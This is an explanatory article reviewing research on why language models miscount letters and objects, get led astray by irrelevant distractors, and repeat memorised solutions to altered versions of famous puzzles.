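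Tokenization mattered more when the question was about a letter's position. GPT-4o was worse at locating letters in longer tokens (a correlation of about −0.25). The models received every word in CharBench as tokens, so the weak correlation for counting only shows that how a word is split makes little difference. It can't show how well the models would have counted if they had been trained on individual letters from the start.

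Rabe and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained two small models, each with about 900 million parameters, on the same text in the same order. One used ordinary token vectors, and the other added information about each token's spelling. To do this, the researchers gave every possible byte (for English text, every letter) its own vector, marked it with its position in the token, added up the first 16 and averaged the result with the ordinary vector. The model with spelling information counted letters with 27.4% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model, and named the letter in a given position with 16.2% accuracy, compared with 10.3%.

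Hidden spelling therefore causes some miscounting, at least in small models. But the improved model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, so there must be other causes. Neither model could reverse any of the 100 words, and both usually wrote them forwards.

### Does the network know the answer and discard it?

A more surprising explanation is that the network computes the correct count and then overrides it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, with the answers 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers. The most likely next token counted as the model's answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some models answered "1" nearly every time. Yet probes trained on the internal state at the end of the word identified the correct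 count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even on words not used in their training.

Datta and colleagues then converted the network's intermediate states into answer probabilities, as if processing had stopped at each one. In the last layers, probability shifted from the correct answer towards the model's most frequent guess. The final layer of one Qwen model raised the probability of "1" by about 30%. The researchers conclude that these layers suppress a correct count.

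There are two reasons for caution. First, Datta and colleagues ran this layer-by-layer analysis only on questions the model got wrong. If no answer is clearly favoured halfway through the network and the final answer is wrong, probability must shift towards that answer in the later layers, whether or not the network ever had a usable count. Second, they also replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from another prompt, and although this pointed to a harmful component in the final layer too, they describe the method as less precise at isolating suppression.

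The other reason is that a probe may succeed without finding a count, because long words tend to contain more of any given letter. In Acharya and colleagues' first set of questions, word length alone predicted the right count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. The letter in the question was also a clue, since about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about e. After the researchers removed these shortcuts, the probes in 14 of the 16 models still beat every predictor that used only the word. The probes also beat the models' own answers by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

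Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the clue from the letter e can't explain their results, though word length might partly explain them. Even the remaining 10 to 15 points may overstate how much information a model encodes but doesn't use, because the probes were trained on hundreds of labelled examples and the models got only three.

Models still seem likely to lose some information on the way to the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar gap when models count repeated tokens, which doesn't involve spelling. Neither Datta and colleagues nor Acharya and colleagues let their models write anything before answering, so their results concern direct answers. A model that keeps a running total in its trace can instead copy the last number it wrote.

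Suppression has the weakest support of these explanations so far. There is stronger evidence that models are bad at counting in a single step, and hidden spelling adds to the difficulty. GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers on "waspbewwy" with the same network and tokens, which shows that all of these obstacles can be overcome.

### Counting letters and words in a paragraph

Longer texts are a harder test of step-by-step counting. In a July 2025 paper, Malek and colleagues had models count occurrences of six words at once, three words, one word or a single letter in paragraphs from Wikipedia. Counting letters in a paragraph, like counting words, is tedious and not trivial, because a 50-word paragraph has well over 200 letters and many people would lose their place. The table shows the share of 20 problems that each model solved at least once in five attempts. All but Gemini 2.0 Flash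 are reasoning models.

| What to count | Minimum length | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 50 words | 100% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| One letter | 150 words | 100% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| One word | 50 words | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One word | 150 words | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Three words | 50 words | 100% | 90% | 90% | 55% |
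| Three words | 150 words | 95% | 55% | 65% | 5% |
| Six words | 50 words | 100% | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Six words | 150 words | 95% | 35% | 25% | 0% |

In letter counting, o1 solved all 40 problems and R1 solved one, even with five tries at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking switched off, solved 30% of the shorter problems and 25% of the longer ones. R1's result shows that being a reasoning model was not enough to solve these problems. Perhaps o1 went through the text letter by letter while R1 took shortcuts, but OpenAI hid o1's full traces from users, so this is a guess.

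Spelling matters much less in word counting, because a common word is often a single token. Accuracy still fell as the paragraphs and lists got longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched plain Gemini 2.0 Flash when there was one word to count and did worse in all four settings with more than one. At the widest gap, plain Flash solved 13 of 20 problems (65%) and Flash Thinking solved one (5%), a difference too large to be chance. The two models may differ in more than their reasoning, so the scores don't prove that reasoning lowered accuracy.

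Even o1 solved fewer than 40% of the problems when it had to count occurrences of three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. Malek and colleagues think that models overlook some occurrences in long texts and that small errors accumulate over many steps. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 can count.

### Code, training and whether the failure still matters

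The most reliable remedy is to let the model run a program. In Python, "strawberry".count("r") returns 3. This works even if the model can't spell the word, because it only has to copy the word into the program, which then checks each character. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in coding solved the counting tasks perfectly when the prompt explicitly asked for Python code, but failed when it contained only the question.

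Training a model to count letters works less well. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter-counting examples with worked reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 68.6% to 64.5%. Training it to count distinct letters instead raised its accuracy on that task to 87.2% but lowered its accuracy on word length from 74.6% to 39.4%. The model seems to have learned each task without learning to count letters in general.

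Rabe and colleagues estimate that, with spelling-aware vectors, their models also needed about 8% less computing power to reach the same performance at predicting text. They tested the method only on small models trained from scratch, and the gain may disappear in much larger ones.

The letter-counting failure itself no longer seems to matter if a line of code gives the right answer every time. People use calculators for long sums, and nobody concludes that they don't understand addition. Few people need a chatbot to count r's, and those who do can ask it to use code or spell the word out.

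The tool helps only if somebody realises that it is needed. Xu and Ma's coding models could write the right program but didn't do so unprompted. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off could have spelled out "waspbewwy" in its answer, as the Claude models did, but it replied with just a number and was wrong every time. A user who doesn't already know the answer has little reason to ask for a check. Letter counting is still a useful test because it can show whether a model switches to a slower method when its first answer is likely to be wrong.

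## Do irrelevant details make reasoning models miscount?

Irrelevant details made several reasoning models of 2025 miscount two objects, but mainly when the details looked like part of a mathematics or programming problem. Researchers call such details distractors. The main experiment is in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine reasoning models. Inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as some resource grows, in this case the length of the model's thinking.

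### An apple, an orange and a 61% probability

Each question begins with two objects, such as an apple and an orange, or a cat and a dog. One to five distractors follow, and the last sentence asks how many fruits, animals or other objects there are. The answer is always 2. In the blog version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, the example includes a friend's riddle in which there is a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange.

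Gema and colleagues generated 2,500 questions with probability text like this and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code that suggest other ways to count. Each set has 500 questions for each number of distractors.

They varied the thinking length in three ways. First, they gave Claude and the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a token budget and told them in capitals to use all of it, while they ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. Second, they left the length free, collected five answers to each question, ranked them by trace length, and compared accuracy at each rank. Third, they gave the models a budget but told them they didn't need to use it all.

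The table shows how accuracy changed as the traces got longer in the first two set-ups.

| | Probability text, length requested | Probability text, length free | Python code, length requested | Python code, length free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No significant change | No significant change |
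| OpenAI o3 | Stable, near 100% | Slight fall, stayed above 92% | Rose | Mixed |

The other two Claude models also got worse with longer reasoning when probability text surrounded the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined with a single distractor, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined only with several. Letting the models stop early did not prevent this, although it reduced Opus 4's losses on the code questions. The instruction to use every token therefore can't fully explain the decline.

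o3 was steadier than Opus 4, but it wasn't always more accurate. On the code questions, OpenAI's models scored lower than Opus 4 did even after its decline. o3 also wrote shorter traces than Opus 4 and R1 on the probability questions, which may be part of why it held up there.

R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic result, but Gema and colleagues ran a compressed version of R1 that stores each of the network's numbers in only 4 bits, and the full model may have done better. The fall also compares shorter and longer answers to the same questions. A commenter on *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* pointed out that confusion could cause both a long trace and a wrong answer.

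### How a model got from 2 to 26

One published failure shows what such a trace looks like. Claude Opus 4 is asked to count a board game and a video game. The prompt adds a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them as presents. It also includes a friend's opinion that there are highly unlikely to be more than 38 games and that the number is highly likely to be divisible by 2. With no reasoning budget, Opus 4 identified the two games, noted that 2 fits both of the friend's remarks, and answered correctly.

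With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model began by writing that there were "at least 2 games". It soon considered the simple reading, in which there are exactly two, but then suggested that figures as precise as 13% and 61% might point to a deeper relationship. It looked for an even number below 38 that it could connect to them and found 26, which is 13 times 2. Later it returned to the simple reading and called it straightforward, but then took the word "calculate" as a sign that the question needed more than counting, and settled on 26.

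Gema and colleagues repeatedly saw this pattern in the traces they read, with the model getting distracted, considering the simple answer, and returning to the distractors. Opus 4 immediately found both games and wrote down the right total, but then rejected it. This differs from counting errors in long paragraphs or crowded pictures, where a model loses track of objects.

### Questions that look like famous paradoxes

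Gema and colleagues suspected that certain wording leads models to expect a hard problem. To test this, they wrote 812 easy questions that resemble well-known paradoxes. One imitates the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The question mentions a room of n people and a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1).

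When asked to think for a given length, Opus 4 and R1 again did worse as they reasoned more. They typically began their reasoning traces by naming the paradox, then tried to apply its complicated solution.

Adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, most of all for o3. If o3 were simply bad at ignoring irrelevant text, its accuracy should have fallen. Gema and colleagues propose that the added text makes the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 focuses on the question itself. They could not check this in o3's traces because OpenAI does not reveal them. If they are right, o3's weakness comes more from familiar wording than from irrelevant text, and is related to the mistakes models make on altered versions of famous puzzles.

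Some of these questions may not be trivial for people either. Gema and colleagues report no human scores for any of their counting questions. Few adults would probably answer 26 to the question about the two games, but the paradox version is closer to a trick question. A reader who has just seen "a room of n people" could easily assume that a question about the number of rooms contains a typo.

### Distractors that did little harm

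Accuracy on the same counting questions stayed close to 100% when Gema and colleagues used distractors from unrelated fields (AI alignment, cognitive biases and philosophy), again with a requested thinking length. The largest drop, about two percentage points, came with the text about cognitive biases. One of the alignment distractors even included a wrong total, in the claim that 90% of models agree with the user that there are 4 items.

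Longer reasoning also did not clearly hurt performance on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced one of these sets, GSM-IC, which adds an irrelevant sentence to such problems. Gema and colleagues used only its most confusing distractors, which were on the same topic as the problem and had numbers of a similar size. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 still showed no meaningful decline.

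This result is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the conditions that caused the worst losses. The models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on the arithmetic problems, less than they wrote on the counting questions with probability text. The arithmetic tests also left out Opus 4 and R1, which had the largest drops in the counting experiment.

Gema and colleagues also point out that GSM-IC's distractors are easy, while their own are harder than the question they surround. A sentence about the philosophy of apples gives a model nothing to calculate, nor does a simple extra fact once the model has solved the problem, but a list of probabilities looks like an unsolved exercise. That would explain why a wrong total of 4 did less damage than a percentage unrelated to the count, but no experiment has tested the effect of a distractor's difficulty separately from that of its subject.

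### Distractors in harder tasks

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested distraction on a much wider range of tasks in *Lost in the Noise*, published in January. They used 11 existing datasets covering question answering from documents, reasoning, alignment (including tests for social bias) and tool use. Each of the 2,766 examples was run without distractors and then with each of three kinds of distractor: random documents, chat histories from unrelated conversations, and "hard negatives", which resemble the question but don't help to answer it.

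The table gives the average scores of five of the seven models.

| | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

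Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80%, based on the fall from 32.4 to 6.3 in the last row. That figure depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero can pull the whole average down. The small Llama model's score on one set of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which caused most of the drop. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss from hard negatives is 38% with the harmonic mean and 29% with an ordinary one.

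These losses are still large, but they vary widely between tasks. Hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. A misleading document is a bigger obstacle when the answer has to come from documents. But R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the competition problems, so strong mathematical ability does not protect every model.

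Few of these tasks are easy for people, so *Lost in the Noise* provides little evidence about how often models fail trivial questions, but it helps explain which distractors cause trouble. Across Lee and colleagues' examples, accuracy was lower and traces were longer when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, which suggests that models reasoned more because the text looked relevant, not because they had more to read. This fits the contrast that Gema and colleagues found between probability text and philosophy.

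Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, on Gema and colleagues' probability questions. They measured attention, the weight a network gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. The model gave distractor tokens far more attention in wrong answers than in right ones. This is consistent with distraction causing the errors, but the measurement can't show which came first, because a model that has already started to calculate with the 61% will also attend to it.

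### Training models to find the useful part

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open-weight models. Special prompts rarely helped. Fine-tuning on worked examples with distractors usually made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to the loss of skills they already had.

Reinforcement learning worked better. A model that fails to ignore the distractor can still reach the correct final answer by luck and be rewarded for it, so Lee and colleagues added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). To earn it, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its trace, which another model checks against a reference text. The model can therefore earn some reward for finding the right information even if its final answer is wrong.

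With hard negatives, the combined rewards raised Qwen3-30B's average from 41.6 to 44.4 (7%), while rewarding the answer alone raised it to 42.3. With the combined rewards, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.6 to 33.4 (36%), and R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 6.3 to 25.6. This last, fourfold increase is inflated in the same way as the 80% loss. With an ordinary average, the model improves from 26.8 to 42.4 (58%).

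The gain for Qwen3-4B is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues report a score of 32.7 elsewhere in the paper for an untrained 4B Qwen model given the same kind of distractor. If that is the fairer baseline, training barely helped. RARE helped the largest of the three models least, and the researchers did not train any model as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear how much the method would help a leading model.

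### Is it sensible to use every detail?

People usually have a reason for putting probabilities in a question. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, and someone who mentions a detail to a colleague normally expects the colleague to consider it. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that it may be desirable for a model to try to use all the information in a prompt. On this view, some of the failures come from reasonably assuming that the person asking included only relevant details, rather than from weak reasoning.

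The best evidence for this view is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which replicates an experiment by Apple researchers. They reported in October 2024 that adding one irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. The Apple team did not release those problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the replication, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant.

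Only 117 of the 945 questions had truly irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took the full set in March 2026, and their accuracy dropped about as much as in the original experiment. On the 117 questions, it dropped by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the apparent distraction therefore came from clauses that could plausibly change the answer, such as one stating that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as 2-pointers.

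The audit is the weak point. Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two often disagreed. Some of GPT-5.5's decisions are hard to reconcile. It accepted a worker's unpaid days off in an earlier month as irrelevant, but rejected the price of an item in an earlier month as ambiguous. If models share a tendency to treat clauses as relevant when people don't, an audit by a model will remove the questions that would reveal it. The accuracy drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, which eases this concern, but human auditors would have been more convincing.

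The argument also works less well for the counting questions. A friend's remark that there are probably no more than 38 games suggests that the total is uncertain, so a careful reader might consider it, but no reasonable assumption about the friend leads to multiplying 13 by 2. Considering a detail can be sensible if the model drops it once it proves irrelevant. Opus 4 answered the same question correctly without reasoning, so it could evidently interpret the prompt as intended.

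The argument fails almost completely when no person chose the text. An AI agent's input often includes search results, earlier conversations and the output of other programs, much of which is irrelevant to the current task. Lee and colleagues gave their models tools and a multi-step workflow, and found that this raised scores without distractors but lowered them with distractors. They suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

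A simple instruction might help with both kinds of input. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" improved accuracy on problems with distractors and did not lower it on the original problems. The model tested, text-davinci-003, predates all reasoning models. None of the system prompts in Gema and colleagues' experiment contained such a sentence, so it is unclear whether it would have kept Opus 4 from answering 26.

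### Distraction in newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the apple-and-orange questions on the leading models of late 2026. The questions have been public since July 2025, so a high score today could partly reflect training on them. Gema and colleagues included a unique string of characters in the data to help developers filter it out, but this works only if developers check for the string.

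*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026) had open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 4 count between 1 and 20 items scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning improved accuracy even though nearly all of the text was irrelevant, but accuracy still fell as the passages got longer.

The paper models this as small errors compounding, as on other tedious problems, except that the chance of error at each item grows with the length of the passage. If that chance rose from 1% to 3%, for example, accuracy on 20 items would fall from 82% to 54%. The surrounding text in this experiment makes the items harder to find but doesn't suggest a different calculation. That may be why reasoning helped here and hurt in the experiment with probability text.

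Irrelevant cues in images also appear in reasoning traces. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning training on images that contain a misleading cue. The reasoning models generally mentioned the cue more often, both overall and in wrong answers. GPT-5 mentioned such cues much more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Longer answers are more likely to mention any given detail, so the comparison between models with and without reasoning training is weaker evidence than the comparison between GPT-5's wrong and right answers.

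*DecoyCount* (October 2026) tested whether unclear questions explain miscounts in pictures that contain decoys, such as lookalike objects. It repeated each question inside a realistic scenario that should make clear what to count. This fixed only 11.9% to 32.7% of the errors, which suggests that vagueness was not the main problem. The scenario helped most where it settled what counts as one object. In most other cases, the model had already miscounted what was in the picture, and later reasoning seldom corrected the number.

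## Why do models get a familiar puzzle wrong after a small change?

A model often recognises a famous puzzle and repeats the well-known solution, even when a changed word or number has made that solution wrong. Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 made this mistake often. Tests of 2026 models have also found the reverse mistake, in which a model answers an ordinary question as if it contained a catch.

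### The chameleon puzzle

In one puzzle that Malek and colleagues use, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all 45 end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour, and the proof uses the remainders after dividing each count by 3. At the start, the remainders for purple, yellow and maroon are 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder, because their results differ by exactly 3. So, whichever chameleons meet, the remainders go from 1, 0, 2 to 0, 2, 1, then to 2, 1, 0 and back, and all three are always different. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and would have the same remainder.

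The altered version, with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, is easy to solve. Each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all 47 are maroon. A model that repeats the old proof will write that the three remainders differ and always will, and answer "no". But the remainders are now 0, 0 and 2, so the proof fails at its first step.

OpenAI's o1 answered the altered question correctly, but its argument was incomplete. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and took the remainder after dividing by 3, which no meeting can change. This remainder starts at 0. It would be 2 if all the chameleons were purple, 1 if they were all yellow and 0 if they were all maroon, so o1 concluded that they could all turn maroon. The calculation rules out purple and yellow, but it doesn't prove that the chameleons can all turn maroon, because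 o1's argument omits that the two equal groups can pair off. Gemini 1.5 Pro also began with remainders, and its answer was wrong.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek and colleagues collected 97 pairs like this for Unpuzzles, a dataset they released in July 2025. They took well-known puzzles from the internet and made small edits meant to make the answer obvious. In one of the originals, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if closed and closing it if open), and so on. Ten lockers end up open, because only the square numbers from 1 to 100 have an odd number of divisors. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

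For 64 of the pairs, the researchers also had models retell the altered question in a new setting with the same logic. For example, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original (97) | Altered (97) | Original (64) | Altered (64) | Retold (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
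| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Across the 97 pairs, every model did worse on the easy version than on the hard one, by 13 points for o3 and 56 for GPT-4o. The reasoning models mostly did better than the other models on the altered questions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did much worse than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash.

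All nine models scored higher on the retold questions than on the altered ones, by 5 to 19 points. The logic is the same in both, so a model that couldn't handle it should fail both. A model that has memorised the famous puzzle should have more trouble with the altered version, because it closely resembles the original. Malek and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the failure to memorisation.

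The way the researchers chose the questions weakens this comparison. They told puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the old solution to the altered puzzle, and to try again if the models didn't. But they kept a retold version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Selecting the altered questions for failure and the retold ones for success would produce some gap even without memorisation. Because of the first filter, the scores also overstate how often models fail after a random small change to a puzzle.

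The solutions are better evidence. Four people checked each one for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found them in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. These two models gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

One altered puzzle was based on the Linda problem, a famous probability puzzle. The original describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The right answer is "bank teller", because adding a condition can't make something more likely. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The right answer is now the second option, because the puzzle has already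 said it is true. The model o1 explained the original problem, correctly stated its lesson, and still answered "bank teller". Opus 4 and R1 made similar mistakes on Gema and colleagues' imitation paradoxes.

Memorisation may not explain every failure. o1 still got 41% of the retold questions wrong, although their answers should have been just as obvious. It may still have matched some retold puzzles to memorised ones, or some questions may have been less clear than their writers thought. Malek and colleagues judged for themselves that the answers were obvious and did not measure how well people did.

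### Is the model correcting a typing error?

One could argue that the models are right to assume a mistake. Someone who types out a famous puzzle with one number changed may have copied it wrongly and may want the answer to the original. The retold questions can't settle this, because a model that corrects supposed typing errors would also do better when there is no famous wording to restore.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Their RoR-Bench contains 158 pairs of text questions and 57 pairs with images, all in Chinese and mostly at primary school level. In one original question, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must work out when they will meet. The answer is 300/130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. o1 got the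 altered version wrong in Chinese and in an English translation.

The researchers then told the models that the questions were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. In a separate test, they first showed the models five other altered questions with their answers. The table gives average scores over five attempts at each text question.

| | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction | Altered, after five examples |
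|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0 | 24.9 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 | 33.0 |

The instruction restored 11 of the 56 points of accuracy that o1 lost and only 4 of R1's 64. It should have restored most of them if the models had mainly been correcting typing errors. It also lowered some models' scores on the original questions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's fell by nearly half. Yan and colleagues found that models given the instruction often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to give a clear answer.

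The instruction is an imperfect test, because models might take a guarantee that the questions are correct to mean that they all have solutions. In fact, 32 of the altered text questions have none, such as one about which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. o1 recognised only 14% of these questions as unsolvable, or 27% with the instruction, and R1 recognised 3% and 9%. But they account for little of the failure. Without them, o1 would score about 34% on the altered questions, or 45% with the instruction.

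Examples helped more than the instruction, but even with five examples, every model in the table scored below 45%. The best result was from o1, whose score rose to 49% when it was given the original question and its solution along with the instruction. Having the original question makes the change easy to find, because a model only has to compare two short texts.

GPT-4o marked all the answers in RoR-Bench, which adds some uncertainty. Malek and colleagues, who used human markers for their main results, found that model markers frequently rejected correct reasoning because it differed from the original puzzle's solution. GPT-4o may have made the same mistake, though probably not often enough to explain a drop of more than 50 points.

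Reasoning did not clearly help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on the altered text questions with thinking on and 27% with it off. In the image questions, many of which alter famous optical illusions, the models that did best on the originals did especially badly on the altered versions. o1 fell from 90% to 19% and GPT-4.5 from 91% to 18%, while Amazon's weaker Nova Pro fell only from 60% to 52%. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were more likely to identify the illusion by name before answering, which helped with the usual question but hurt when the question had changed.

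Some altered questions still give a reader good reason to expect a trick. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of 30 riddles with the trick removed, includes one about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday and stays for three days. In the original, he leaves on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain, but the question is still "How is this possible?" A person who looks for a hidden meaning here is responding sensibly to the wording. The question about two cars driving apart gives no such reason to look for one.

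Even if a typing error is likely, silently answering a different question is a poor response. A model can answer the question as written and add that a well-known version has a different answer, so that the user has the right answer either way.

### Changes that leave the difficulty the same

The typing-error objection doesn't apply when every version of a question is equally ordinary. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. In the basic version, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing N and M doesn't make the question harder, so a model with a general method should do about equally well with any numbers.

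In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Control questions asked other things about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the main question did well on these, so they could evidently read the numbers, add them up and work out that Alice is a girl.

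Because the Alice questions had been public since May 2024, Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer versions. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends. DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% on it and o1-mini 53%, and both models' scores varied widely between questions that differed only in their numbers. Ordinary models did much worse. DeepSeek V3, from which R1 was made, and Llama 3.1 405B averaged well below 20% across the friends questions and two harder sets. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the same three sets, and their scores varied only slightly. Their training data is secret, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it contained similar questions.

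The most extreme result came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning traces. It scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.3% on the friends questions.

The swings probably exaggerate how much the numbers matter. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely output nearly every time. If a change in the numbers makes a wrong answer slightly more likely than the right one, when before it was slightly less likely, the share of correct answers can drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. The researchers report the same main pattern at other settings, and even if the swings are exaggerated, irrelevant numbers still determine whether the user gets the right answer.

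These failures need a different explanation from those in Unpuzzles. GPT-4 wasn't repeating the solution to a famous puzzle, because the Alice question wasn't famous when OpenAI trained the model. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise that questions with different numbers have the same structure. A model may have learned many partial patterns that work for some combinations of numbers but not others.

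Training on a question can hide this weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice questions and got nearly all of them right. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it failed badly on a then-unpublished version that mentioned both. To see whether exposure to the questions could cause this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original and was high when Bob replaced Alice, but it stayed low on the version with both. A high score on a published puzzle is therefore weak evidence of a general skill, though the experiment doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Claude on the questions.

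### Walking to the car wash

The car wash question is also an altered version of a familiar one, because the usual advice for a trip of 50 metres is to walk.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorted the wrong answers it collected into three groups. About 70% were based only on the distance. Another 20% added other arguments for walking, such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% noted that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these told the user to drive the car through the wash after arriving on foot.

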